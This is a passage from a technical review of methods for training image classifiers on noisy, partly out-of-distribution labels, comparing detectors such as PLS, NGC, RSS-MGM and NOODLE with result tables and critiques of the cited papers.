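Suppose there are ten classes and all copies of an image get the same prediction. If one class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the pseudo-loss is 0.11. If every class has a probability of 0.1, all the g_k equal 1 and the pseudo-loss is 23. A mixture model turns these values into weights between 0 and 1, so an uncertain new label has little influence on training.

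PLS uses agreement to separate clean from bad samples, and certainty to separate bad samples it can relabel from those it cannot. The samples it cannot relabel should include most of the OOD samples, along with mislabelled ones that the network has not learned to recognise. Adding the weights to the full method raised accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% mislabelled samples, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 with 20% mislabelled and 40% OOD samples, and by 1.3 points on CNWL with 40% noise.

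PLS also beat two methods that explicitly try to identify OOD samples. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of each kind of noise, it reached 76.3% accuracy, against 73.0% for SNCF and 70.5% for DSOS. The methods differ in other ways too, but training a strong classifier evidently does not require putting OOD samples in a separate group.

### Better detection with lower accuracy

Albert and colleagues (2024) compared PLS, RRL (which uses neighbours) and a plane fitted to the output of each. For each detector, they trained a plain classifier on only the CNWL images it accepted, so relabelling could not hide the effect of the selection. The oracle in the table uses the true status of every image. All values are percentages.

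| Noise | Detector | AUROC | Clean recall | Noise recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | – | – | – | 56.9 |
| 20% | PLS (loss) | 66.4 | 81.9 | 50.9 | 59.5 |
| 20% | RRL (neighbours) | 58.4 | 94.6 | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| 20% | Plane fitted to PLS | 84.9 | 89.3 | 80.5 | 58.6 |
| 20% | Plane fitted to RRL | 84.9 | 89.3 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| 20% | Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60.2 |
| 80% | None | – | – | – | 38.5 |
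| 80% | PLS (loss) | 58.1 | 86.7 | 29.5 | 45.1 |
| 80% | RRL (neighbours) | 54.8 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 43.1 |
| 80% | Plane fitted to PLS | 63.4 | 95.1 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| 80% | Plane fitted to RRL | 62.3 | 93.4 | 31.2 | 41.7 |
| 80% | Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.2 |

At both noise levels, the planes detect bad images better than PLS and RRL but lead to worse classifiers. At 20% noise, the recalls imply that PLS and the plane fitted to it each accept about 37,700 of the 50,000 images. About 4,900 of the images PLS accepts are bad, compared with 1,950 for the plane, yet the classifier trained on the plane's selection is 0.9 points less accurate.

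Albert and colleagues attribute this to the plain-background images described earlier, which selecting by the plane misses but selecting by loss mostly keeps. By their explanation, losing a few thousand such images does more harm than including a few thousand bad ones.

That explanation is less convincing at 80% noise, where only about 10,000 images are clean. The plane fitted to PLS rejects about 490 of them, or five per class, while PLS rejects 1,330. Five images per class seem too few to account for a gap of 3.8 points.

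Which bad images each detector accepts may also matter. About three quarters of the images that PLS accepts at this noise level are bad, yet its classifier comes within 1.1 points of the oracle's. A bad image has a low loss when the network already gives its label a high probability, so it may resemble the class and do little harm. The plane cannot identify mislabelled images, so it may accept more harmful ones. CNWL does not record which bad images are mislabelled, so the experiment cannot test this.

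### Which detectors share their mistakes

Combining two detectors helps only if their mistakes differ. On CNWL with 20% noise, Albert and colleagues found that the scores of PLS and RRL had a correlation above 0.8 during training, while the plane's scores had a correlation below 0.5 with either. The planes fitted to PLS and to RRL were highly correlated with each other.

Useful detectors always correlate to some extent, because they all respond to the same bad samples. If detectors with the recalls in the table made mistakes independently, their flags would correlate at about 0.07 for PLS and RRL and 0.20 for PLS and its plane. The published correlations probably use continuous scores, so the comparison is rough, but the published 0.8 is so far above 0.07 that the loss and neighbour signals must share many mistakes.

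This is plausible because both signals depend on how a network trained with the noisy labels represents the image. An image that looks unlike the rest of its class tends to have both a high loss and neighbours with other labels. The plane is fitted to flags in a feature space learned without labels, so the labels affect it only through those flags.

Suppose two detectors each flag 10% of the clean images and 80% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. Then only 1% of the clean images get two flags, while 96% of the bad ones get at least one. If the detectors always made the same mistakes, these figures would be 10% and 80%, and the second detector would add nothing.

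Even if the two signals make independent mistakes, a simple rule for combining them has to trade catching bad images against keeping clean ones. Removing only the images that both signals flag keeps 99% of the clean images but catches just 64% of the bad ones. If one flag is enough to remove an image, the rule catches 96% of the bad images but keeps only 81% of the clean ones.

### Alternating between the loss and the plane

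Albert and colleagues tested several ways of combining PLS with the plane fitted to it. These runs used the full PLS training method, which can relabel the images it rejects, instead of the plain classifier above. "AND" treats an image as bad if both detectors reject it, and "OR" if at least one does. The table gives test accuracy on CNWL, in per cent.

| Rule | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
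| PLS alone | 62.3 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| Plane alone | 63.0 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 47.1 |
| AND | 62.7 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| OR | 58.8 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 45.9 |
| Plane in the first half, then PLS | 62.9 | 59.9 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| PLS in the first half, then plane | 63.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 49.2 |
| Alternating every epoch | 64.2 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 49.7 |
| Oracle | 64.1 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 50.2 |

OR does worst at every noise level because it rejects any clean image that either detector rejects. It loses both the cluttered pictures that PLS wrongly rejects and the plain-background pictures that the plane wrongly rejects. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, the recalls in the earlier table would leave OR with only 0.819 × 0.893 = 73% of the clean images at 20% noise. OR catches more bad images than either detector alone, but not enough to make up for this loss.

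AND, by contrast, keeps nearly all the clean images but cannot catch more bad images than the weaker detector, so at 20% noise it catches at most 51% of them. Its accuracy is close to that of PLS alone.

The best rule, Linear Separation Alternating (LSA), uses PLS in one epoch and the plane in the next, so a clean image that only one detector rejects still counts as clean in every second epoch. Alternating can also correct PLS's mistakes. If PLS wrongly rejects a cluttered image, the network can still train on the image's given label during the plane's epochs, which lowers the loss and makes PLS more likely to accept the image next time. Consistent with this, the loss was a better detector when training alternated than when PLS ran alone.

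Halving the influence of disputed images does not fully explain the gain. When Albert and colleagues chose a detector at random for each image, accuracy was 63.2% at 20% noise and 46.2% at 80%. Strict alternation reached 64.4% and 49.5%, and a random choice for each epoch reached 64.4% and 48.3%. They conclude that each detector should be used for at least one epoch at a time, but do not establish why.

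When training switches only once, starting with PLS and ending with the plane beats the reverse order at every noise level. Albert and colleagues suggest that the simple pictures the plane misses matter less once the network has learned the basic features of each class.

The plane alone now beats PLS alone at 20% and 40% noise, although it led to the worse classifier in the earlier test. Relabelling probably explains the change. If the plane wrongly rejects a snorkel on a white background, the network can easily recognise the snorkel and restore its label. The finding that better detection lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on what the training method does with rejected images.

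At 20% noise, alternation and the oracle differ by no more than the variation between runs. At the higher levels, alternation closes 69 to 80% of the gap between PLS and the oracle. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Albert and colleagues compared the rules on the same held-out images they used to report accuracy. Results also vary between their experiments. At 80% noise, alternation scores 49.7% in this table and 48.2% in another, a larger difference than the one between alternation and PLS in this table.

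The evidence from uncontrolled web data is weaker. On mini-WebVision, the alternating method reached 81.4%, against 79.0% for the original PLS, but it also started from a network pretrained with SimCLR and used stronger image alterations. Without the pretraining it reached 78.7%, slightly below PLS. The paper does not test PLS with both additions on this dataset, so it is unclear how much the alternation contributes.

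Alternation also helped ProMix, a method that trains two networks, raising its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.0% on CNWL with 40% noise and from 46.5% to 51.0% with 80% noise. When PLS started from a CLIP vision transformer, alternation added 2.2 points on CNWL with 80% noise but only 0.1 points on mini-WebVision. The transformer made a much larger difference than alternation, giving 80.0% accuracy at 80% noise without it.

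### Cutting the neighbour graph with confidence

LSA keeps its two signals apart. Wu, Wei and colleagues, in *NGC* (2021), instead use the network's confidence to improve a neighbour graph. Their method, noisy graph cleaning (NGC), builds on the same idea as TopoFilter, which keeps the largest connected group of each class. That idea fails when OOD images form a bridge between the clean images and a group of bad ones. NGC removes uncertain images first, in the hope of breaking such bridges:

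1. Link each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space.
2. Spread the class scores along the links, so that each image ends up with a mixture of its own scores and those of its neighbours.
3. Keep an image with its given label if that label's score is above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Otherwise, keep it with its top-scoring class as the new label if that score passes a high threshold. Remove all other images.
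4. For each class, keep only the largest group of images that are still connected.

The second step starts from the given label for images that NGC currently considers clean, and from the network's averaged predictions for the rest. The new scores Ỹ minimise

½α × sum over i, j of W_ij ‖ỹ_i/√d_i − ỹ_j/√d_j‖² + (1 − α) ‖Y − Ỹ‖²

Y holds the starting scores, y_i and ỹ_i are the starting and new scores of image i, W_ij is the strength of the link between images i and j, and d_i is the total strength of image i's links. The first term gives linked images similar scores, as in SNCF, and the second keeps the new scores close to the starting ones. With α = 0.5, as in the paper, an image's new scores are roughly half its own starting scores and half its neighbours' scores.

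Suppose there are ten classes, and an image of a cat is mislabelled "dog". The network gives it a score of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". If the image's neighbours average 0.90 and 0.03, its new scores are about 0.75 and 0.04. The score for "dog" is below 1/10, so NGC can relabel the image as a cat if 0.75 passes the threshold.

The condition for keeping a given label is very lenient. An image labelled "dog" would keep that label even if "dog" scored 0.12 and "cat" 0.70. A lighthouse labelled "frog" could also pass if the prediction was nearly flat and "frog" scored just above 0.10. The method then relies on the connected groups to remove these mistakes. The mislabelled cat has few links to other images labelled "dog", so it will probably drop out in the last step.

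Predictions and neighbours are therefore used to correct mislabelled samples, and confidence and connection are then used to remove OOD samples and any that are still mislabelled. *NGC* reports that using either filter alone left far more bad samples than using both. The table shows how removing each part affected test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100. The middle column gives results with 20,000 Places365 images added to the original 50,000 images.

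| Version | 50% random errors | 50% random errors plus OOD images | 80% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.9 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| No score spreading | 74.2 | 72.9 | 55.6 |
| No confidence filter | 73.2 | 63.8 | 37.8 |
| No connection filter | 67.2 | 65.3 | 35.2 |
| No class-level contrastive loss | 58.1 | 55.1 | 41.4 |

Removing the confidence filter lowers the score by 2.7 points without OOD images and 9.7 with them, which supports its intended role of excluding OOD images. But removing it lowers the score by 24.9 points at 80% random errors, where there are no OOD images, so the filter also does more than that. In the first two columns, dropping the contrastive term that pulls selected images of the same class together lowers the score most. As with the LOF method, much of the benefit comes from reshaping the features.

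NGC beat DivideMix by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 with the Places365 images, but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-10. On mini-WebVision, NGC reached 79.2% and DivideMix reached 77.3%.

The cleaned features also help to recognise new OOD images after training. NGC compares each new image with the average feature vector of every class and treats low similarity to all of them as a sign that the image is OOD. On CIFAR-10 with Places365, this gave an AUROC of 94.3%, against 71.1% for DivideMix using its highest predicted probability as the score. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, with 91.2% against 85.8%. Places365 images were also in the training data, so the test does not cover new sources of OOD images.

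### Several tests on one network's output

RSS-MGM, the 2025 method from *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, combines signals without using neighbours. It selects clean samples by agreement with the given label, identifies OOD samples by comparing two views, and uses the logit margin to choose which samples to relabel.

The clean test combines two conditions, accepting a sample if 1 − JSD is above 0.75 or if the probability of the given label, p_y, is above 0.9. But the JSD depends only on p_y, as shown in the section on disagreement, and 1 − JSD exceeds 0.75 once p_y is above about 0.58. Every sample that meets the second condition therefore also meets the first, so the second is redundant at these thresholds.

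The paper's account of the OOD test is also inconsistent. According to the text, predictions for OOD samples barely differ between the two views, but the formula flags samples as OOD when their top predicted classes differ. The formula matches the test in Jo-SRC, and the experiments presumably use the formula.

The ablation uses CIFAR80N-O with 20% random errors.

| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
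| Full method | 67.3 |
| No clean-sample module | 65.5 |
| No margin module (view comparison and logit margin) | 65.4 |
| Neither module | 62.5 |
| No view comparison | 64.8 |
| No logit margin | 65.4 |
| No semi-supervised learning from relabelled samples | 66.5 |

Each module adds about 2 points of accuracy. Removing only the view comparison lowers accuracy slightly more than removing the whole margin module, perhaps because the method then relabels some OOD samples it would otherwise discard. The differences are small and come from a single noise setting. The experiment measures only the classifier's accuracy, not how well the view comparison separates OOD from mislabelled samples.

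### Neighbours in one space, rejection in another

*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* uses geometry and predictions for different decisions. Its network has two parts that take their input from the same feature extractor. One learns a feature space with a typical point, or prototype, for each class. The other is the set of yes-or-no classifiers mentioned earlier, one per class.

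The method uses a sample's neighbours to decide whether it is clean. It finds the nearest ones in the prototype space and averages the outputs of their yes-or-no classifiers, giving closer neighbours more weight. The neighbour margin is the average for the given label minus the average for the strongest other class, or for the three strongest under random noise. If a cat's neighbours average 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", its margin is 0.8 when the label is "cat" and −0.8 when it is "dog". Each class has its own margin cut-off, so that easy classes do not dominate the clean set.

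Rejection by the yes-or-no classifiers is meant to identify OOD samples among the rest. If r_k is the probability that a sample does not belong to class k, the paper defines the negative margin as

|r_y − largest r_k among the other classes|

and treats small values as a sign of an OOD sample. The idea is that every classifier rejects such a sample about equally strongly.

As printed, however, the formula does not separate OOD from mislabelled samples. A lighthouse labelled "frog" might have r = 0.95 for "frog" and between 0.93 and 0.99 for the other classes, giving a margin of 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. A cat labelled "dog" might have r = 0.95 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.99 for "truck", which also gives 0.04. Using the smallest r_k instead of the largest would give 0.02 for the lighthouse and 0.90 for the cat. The released code may differ from the printed formula.

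The method also sets in advance the share of samples it flags as OOD. It works best when it flags at most the 10% of samples with the smallest negative margins, even though 20% of the training samples in CIFAR80N are OOD. Flagging more lowered performance, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful samples from known classes. This loss would be expected if the score confuses known-class samples with OOD ones.

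The method treats all remaining samples as mislabelled and gives each a weight based on its neighbour margin. It uses these samples to train the prototypes, with pseudo-labels in place of their given labels.

The ablation adds the training losses one by one but never removes either margin, so it gives no direct evidence that the negative margin helps. On CIFAR80N with 80% random errors, accuracy was 34.0% after the warm-up and 47.0% after training on the clean samples chosen by the neighbour margin. Adding the other losses raised it to 49.3%. With 40% of labels moved to similar classes, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 66.2% and then to 67.3%. Most of the gain came with the clean selection, but that step also included the rest of the training after the 50-epoch warm-up.

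The next table compares these methods on CIFAR80N. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Method | Main signals | 20% random | 80% random | 40% to similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | loss | 57.5 | 21.2 | 37.5 |
| NGC | confidence and neighbour graph | 64.7 | 37.1 | 47.8 |
| RSS-MGM | agreement, two views, logit margin | 67.3 | 39.9 | 59.8 |
| Dual-space method | neighbours and yes-or-no classifiers | 69.6 | 49.3 | 67.3 |

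The dual-space method clearly performs best, especially under heavy noise. NGC also uses neighbours but does worse than RSS-MGM, so adding geometry does not guarantee a better result.

The ranking changes on three web-crawled datasets of aircraft types, bird species and car models. All the methods in the next table start from a network trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Aircraft | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
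| DivideMix | 82.5 | 74.4 | 84.3 |
| PLS | 87.6 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| PLS alternating with the plane | 87.7 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| RSS-MGM | 85.8 | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Dual-space method | 89.9 | 81.0 | 89.5 |

The dual-space method does best on aircraft, but RSS-MGM, which doesn't use neighbours, does best on birds and cars. The papers used different training settings, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence for either approach. NGC is missing from this table because its results in the dual-space paper are probably a copying error. They match, to the last digit, the results that other papers give for a different method, Peer-learning.

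## Samples that confidence and geometry both misjudge

Suppose a training set contains two images labelled "cat": a hairless cat half hidden behind a curtain, which is clean, and a leopard, which is OOD. A network might give both a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and place both at the edge of the cat region in feature space. The loss, the certainty and the neighbours then look the same for both images, so no cut-off on these signals, alone or combined, can keep the cat and reject the leopard.

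The problem is probably worse for medical images. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unleashing the Potential of Open-set Noisy Samples Against Label Noise* that even the known classes look alike, which makes OOD samples harder to identify.

Researchers who test detectors on new images call an input near-OOD if it resembles the known classes and far-OOD if it doesn't. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-100 photograph is near-OOD and a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. By the same definition, the leopard is a near-OOD training sample and a lighthouse among animal pictures is a far-OOD one.

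### Evidence from training samples

Whether an OOD sample gets an uncertain prediction depends on its label as well as its appearance. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the training set contains many leopards. After the warm-up, the network roughly reproduces how often such images carry each label. If the leopards have random labels, it predicts about 1/3 for each class, with an entropy of 1.10. If they are all labelled "cat", it predicts "cat" with near certainty, with an entropy close to 0. A hard clean image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, so by entropy it looks far more suspicious than a leopard labelled "cat".

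Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, call OOD noise easy if its labels are random and hard if each outside class gets the label of the most similar known class. They prove that entropy is at least as high for easy noise as for clean samples, but can be higher or lower for hard noise. They trained networks for 20 epochs on ImageNet classes with 40% OOD samples, taken from other ImageNet classes. Entropy separated easy noise from clean samples much better than it separated hard noise. Starting from an encoder pretrained without labels or from CLIP's image encoder made little difference for hard noise.

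Comparing the image with class names worked better for both kinds. The score is the image's CLIP similarity to its given class name, minus its highest similarity to any other name on a list. If the leopard scores 0.26 for "cat" and 0.31 for "leopard", the result is −0.05, which is suspicious. This works only if the list contains "leopard" or something close to it. Feng and colleagues suggest using either a set of suspected true classes or a large general list, such as the 1,000 ImageNet names. Their test may overstate how well the method works, because its OOD samples come from ImageNet classes, whereas a web crawl also returns things that no such list includes. They show the results as histograms, without an AUROC.

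A cat labelled "dog" also gets a negative score, so the score alone doesn't separate mislabelled from OOD samples. The name with the highest similarity might separate them, because "cat" is in the label set and "leopard" is not. Feng and colleagues do not test this, because they compare only OOD and clean samples.

In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 scores for training samples, including AUM and dataset cartography, on eight kinds of difficulty, mainly using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Random label errors and images from an unrelated dataset were much easier to find than either label errors that depend on the image or correctly labelled images made atypical by magnifying them or shifting them partly out of the frame. Scores that follow the network's confidence during training did best overall.

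The main experiments add one kind of difficulty at a time, so they don't measure how often a score confuses an atypical clean image with an OOD one. Seedat and colleagues themselves stress that these scores cannot tell which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. (Their "near OOD" images are noisy or retextured pictures of known classes, which count as clean here.)

### Label noise weakens 20 OOD detectors

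*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) measured the overlap in more detail, using new images. It applied 20 OOD detectors, none of which requires retraining the network, to 396 classifiers, most of them trained with wrong labels. The classifiers covered every combination of three network architectures, 22 sets of training labels, three random seeds and two stopping points. Four of the label sets were clean, six had real errors and 12 had artificial errors at the same rates as the real ones. The OOD inputs came from seven datasets, including handwritten digits, satellite images and food.

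The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for separating images of known classes from OOD inputs. Each value comes from the best classifier trained on that label set, and the label errors are real. Energy is −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), so it is low if at least one logit is large. Unlike the softmax, it changes when all the logits fall by the same amount. GRAM checks whether the products of features in several layers lie in the range seen for the predicted class.

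| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| Distance to near neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
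| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

When 9% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and classifiers fell by more than 5%. Detectors that measure distances between features were the most robust, especially on Clothing1M. GRAM ranked first overall, but it did well with only one of the three architectures and was often worse than chance with the others.

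Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then scored the correctly and the wrongly classified test images separately. The highest predicted probability had a median AUROC of about 50% for separating misclassified images from OOD inputs, so it often did no better than chance. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 60%: GRAM, two based on the Mahalanobis distance, and one that combines energy with the distance from the main directions of the training features. None of the others exceeded 55%.

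This explains much of the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect OOD inputs. The overall AUROC is again a weighted average, this time of the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images. If these are 95% and 50%, a classifier with 95% accuracy has an overall AUROC of 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.8%, and one with 70% accuracy has 81.5%. The second classifier scores lower only because it misclassifies more images. In the experiments, the AUROC for misclassified images was at most weakly related to accuracy, so a better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would not be much easier to tell from OOD inputs.

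Random label errors did more harm than real ones at the same rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real errors fall on particular classes and images, so the network can learn to be less confident on those, while random errors lower its confidence everywhere.

They also tested near-OOD inputs by pretraining networks on ImageNet, training them on half of the classes in a bird or aircraft dataset, and using the other half as OOD inputs at three levels of difficulty. More label noise and more similar classes each moved the AUROC closer to 50%, and all 20 detectors were poor at separating misclassified images from OOD inputs.

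### Uncertainty collapse

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used ordinary training, which doesn't correct for wrong labels. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods designed for noisy labels avoid the problem. They trained networks with seven of these methods, froze the networks and scored new inputs by energy. For a CIFAR-100 network, the near out-of-distribution inputs were CIFAR-10 images, and the far ones came from five datasets, including house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. The table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-100 with 50% random label errors.

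| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near inputs | AUROC, far inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |
| L2B | 58.4 | 68.4 | 60.3 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection here. ProMix has the best accuracy but is much worse than UNICON at detecting far-OOD inputs, and RRL is no better than chance on near-OOD inputs. On Food-101N, however, RRL had both the best accuracy (85.0%) and the best AUROC for far-OOD inputs (97.7%).

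Surprisingly, five of the seven methods detected near inputs better than far ones, so similarity to a known class can't be the only reason for the failures. Perhaps training on noisy labels also produces large logits for some very unfamiliar images, but the paper does not examine this.

Mao and colleagues use the term uncertainty collapse for the problem that misclassified images with low confidence end up with the same scores as OOD inputs and similar features. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified images from OOD inputs was about 71% after training on clean labels and about 50% after training on noisy ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that noisy training moves the errors closer to the OOD inputs. But the number of misclassified images also fell, so part of the drop in AUROC could instead come from a change in which images are misclassified. If noise-robust training fixes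 the easier mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to tell from OOD inputs even if no image has moved.

They also report that 93.2% of misclassified images, pooled over their experiments, had low confidence. "Low" here means below the median for the whole test set, so half of all test images count as low-confidence. An accurate CIFAR-10 classifier could give an image a probability of 0.99 and the image could still fall into this half. The share also varies a lot between noise settings. Mao and colleagues list group sizes for seven settings, which give a share of 95% on CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors but only 64% on CIFAR-100 with 50%. The 64% comes from a network with about 32% accuracy, far below any in the table above, so the breakdown may not apply to the methods in that table.

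To compare the features, Mao and colleagues use two measures of how many dimensions a group of samples fills. The participation ratio counts the directions that contribute to the group's spread. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along the main directions, it is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one of them has a variance of 9 and the other nine have 1 each, the ratio is 18²/90 = 3.6, because most of the spread lies along one line. Intrinsic dimension is more local and measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. The table gives both measures for CIFAR-100 with 50% random errors.

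| Group | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 50–69 | 12.6 |
| OOD inputs | 35–42 | 10.8 |
| Misclassified | 23–30 | 8.8 |

The misclassified images vary in fewer ways than the correctly classified ones, and on both measures they are closer to the OOD inputs. Mao and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels lead the network to ignore class-specific details, which leaves these images near the boundaries between classes, where OOD inputs also lie. But both measures describe only the shape of a group, and two groups of equal dimension can lie far apart. The misclassified images and the OOD inputs also deviate from the rest in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.84), which is better evidence that they overlap. Most of these results come from single training runs.

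### What carries over to the training set

Humblot-Renaux et al. and Mao et al. score new inputs after training, not the training samples, so their results are only indirectly relevant to separating clean, mislabelled and OOD training samples.

The overlap between hard and OOD images at test time probably also occurs in training data. A hard training image, like a misclassified test image, is one whose true class the network fails to predict. If the prediction is also uncertain, a detector based on certainty will count the image as OOD. The supposed OOD group would then contain hard images of known classes, some with correct labels and some with wrong ones.

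Unlike new inputs, training samples come with labels, so we can check whether each sample agrees with its label. This helps catch a lighthouse labelled "frog" at random, but does little to tell the leopard from the hairless cat, since both agree equally well with the label "cat".

These studies mostly examine fully trained networks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that stopping training early improved almost all the OOD detectors they tested, so the overlap may be smaller just after the warm-up, before memorisation begins.

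Humblot-Renaux and colleagues considered only mislabelled samples, but OOD samples in the training set also shape the features. Feng and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-100 with OOD samples and then tested how well the highest predicted probability detected new OOD inputs. Raising the share of OOD samples from 10% to 40% lowered the AUROC from 80.4% to 75.4% when their labels were random, and from 77.0% to 66.4% when each outside class had the label of the most similar known class. Yet at 40%, the network trained with similar labels classified more accurately than the one trained with random labels (82.9% against 71.4%). If web noise consists mostly of OOD samples that resemble the class they are labelled as, it could therefore weaken OOD detection while accuracy stays high.

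### Virtual outliers

One proposed repair creates artificial OOD points in feature space during training and teaches the network to give them high energy. Mao and colleagues add this to existing methods as an extra loss term, which they call Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR). It needs no real OOD images and uses only the training samples that the existing method already trusts. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GAMR*, a paper that shares several authors with the VMR study, describe a closely related procedure in detail:

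1. Fit a mixture model to the losses, and trust only samples that fall in the low-loss group for several epochs in a row.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each feature among the trusted samples. These limits define a box in feature space.
3. Draw random points from the box and keep those that lie more than a set distance from the centre of every class.
4. Train the network to give trusted samples low energy and the random points high energy.

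If x is a trusted sample and v is a virtual outlier, the loss in the last step is

−log(1 − σ(E(x))) − log σ(E(v))

where E is the energy and σ(E) = 1/(1 + exp(−E)). An energy of −4 costs 0.02 for a trusted sample and 4.02 for a virtual outlier.

Peng and colleagues apply this directly to the training set to try to separate hard clean samples from bad ones. They argue that it pulls each class together, moving its hard samples towards the centre, and report the clearest gains in accuracy under asymmetric noise. But the trusted set leaves out many hard clean samples because their losses are high. If virtual outliers land near those samples, training could push the samples away from their class instead. The method also doesn't separate mislabelled samples from OOD ones.

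The table shows the effect of adding VMR to PSSCL on CIFAR-10. The last column gives FPR95, the share of far inputs that the network accepts when the energy cut-off accepts 95% of known-class images. All values are percentages, given first without VMR and then with it.

| Label errors | Accuracy | AUROC, far inputs | Far inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 96.4 / 97.2 | 93.4 / 95.8 | 24.0 / 18.3 |
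| Random 50% | 95.6 / 96.3 | 92.3 / 95.9 | 26.4 / 19.6 |
| Random 80% | 93.7 / 95.9 | 87.8 / 91.0 | 31.1 / 26.3 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 93.9 / 94.4 | 87.5 / 93.7 | 33.8 / 22.3 |

VMR improved every value, but PSSCL was already one of the better methods for far inputs on CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't show whether VMR would help weaker methods such as DivideMix and RRL. On CIFAR-10N, Mao and colleagues report a larger gain, from 82.6% to 96.2%. The 82.6% is less certain, because five of the six methods in their CIFAR-10N comparison have identical AUROCs for two different sets of labels, which looks like a copying error.

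Mao and colleagues say that the repair helps far inputs more consistently than near ones, but they give no figures for near inputs. One possible reason is where *GAMR* places its virtual outliers. If there are 512 features, each between 0 and 1, a random point in that space is typically at least 6.5 away from any class centre. An image whose features each differ from the centre by about 0.1 is only 2.3 away. Nearly all the virtual points therefore lie far outside the classes, and a leopard image may be much closer to the cat class than any virtual point is. VMR is meant to place its points nearer the class boundaries, but the preprint doesn't give its exact rule.

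### Loss correction and low-rank features

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) combines a correction for wrong labels with a constraint on the features. Its method, NOODLE, can use several kinds of loss correction. One learns a matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that an image of class i carries the label j. The network predicts the true class, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the given label. Suppose 40% of cats carry the label "dog". If the network predicts "cat" with certainty for one of them, the loss is only −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so training pushes it less towards memorising the wrong label.

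The constraint relies on the idea that the features of K well-separated classes vary mainly along about K directions. For each batch, NOODLE finds the K main directions and splits every feature vector h into two parts:

h = QQᵀh + (h − QQᵀh)

The columns of Q are the main directions, so the first part is what those directions describe and the second is the remainder. The extra loss is the sum of the remainders' lengths. This pushes most remainders towards zero but allows large ones for a few unusual images. After training, NOODLE scores new inputs by their distance to training features, such as the distance to the k-th nearest one.

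The table gives FPR95, in per cent, averaged over six OOD datasets, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random label errors. Lower values are better. All the methods use distances to near neighbours. "Plain" has no protection against wrong labels, and the two matrix methods correct the loss but don't constrain the features.

| Method | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.7 |
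| DivideMix | 56.2 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| Matrix correction (CM) | 18.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 |
| Matrix correction (VolMinNet) | 16.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |
| NOODLE | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 |

Loss correction accounts for most of the improvement over plain training, and the constraint on the features adds another 3 to 4 points over the best matrix method. NOODLE has the lowest average on the human labelling errors in CIFAR-100N, at 36.5% against 43.2% for the next best method. DivideMix again does poorly, although its result is oddly worse at 10% noise than at 50%.

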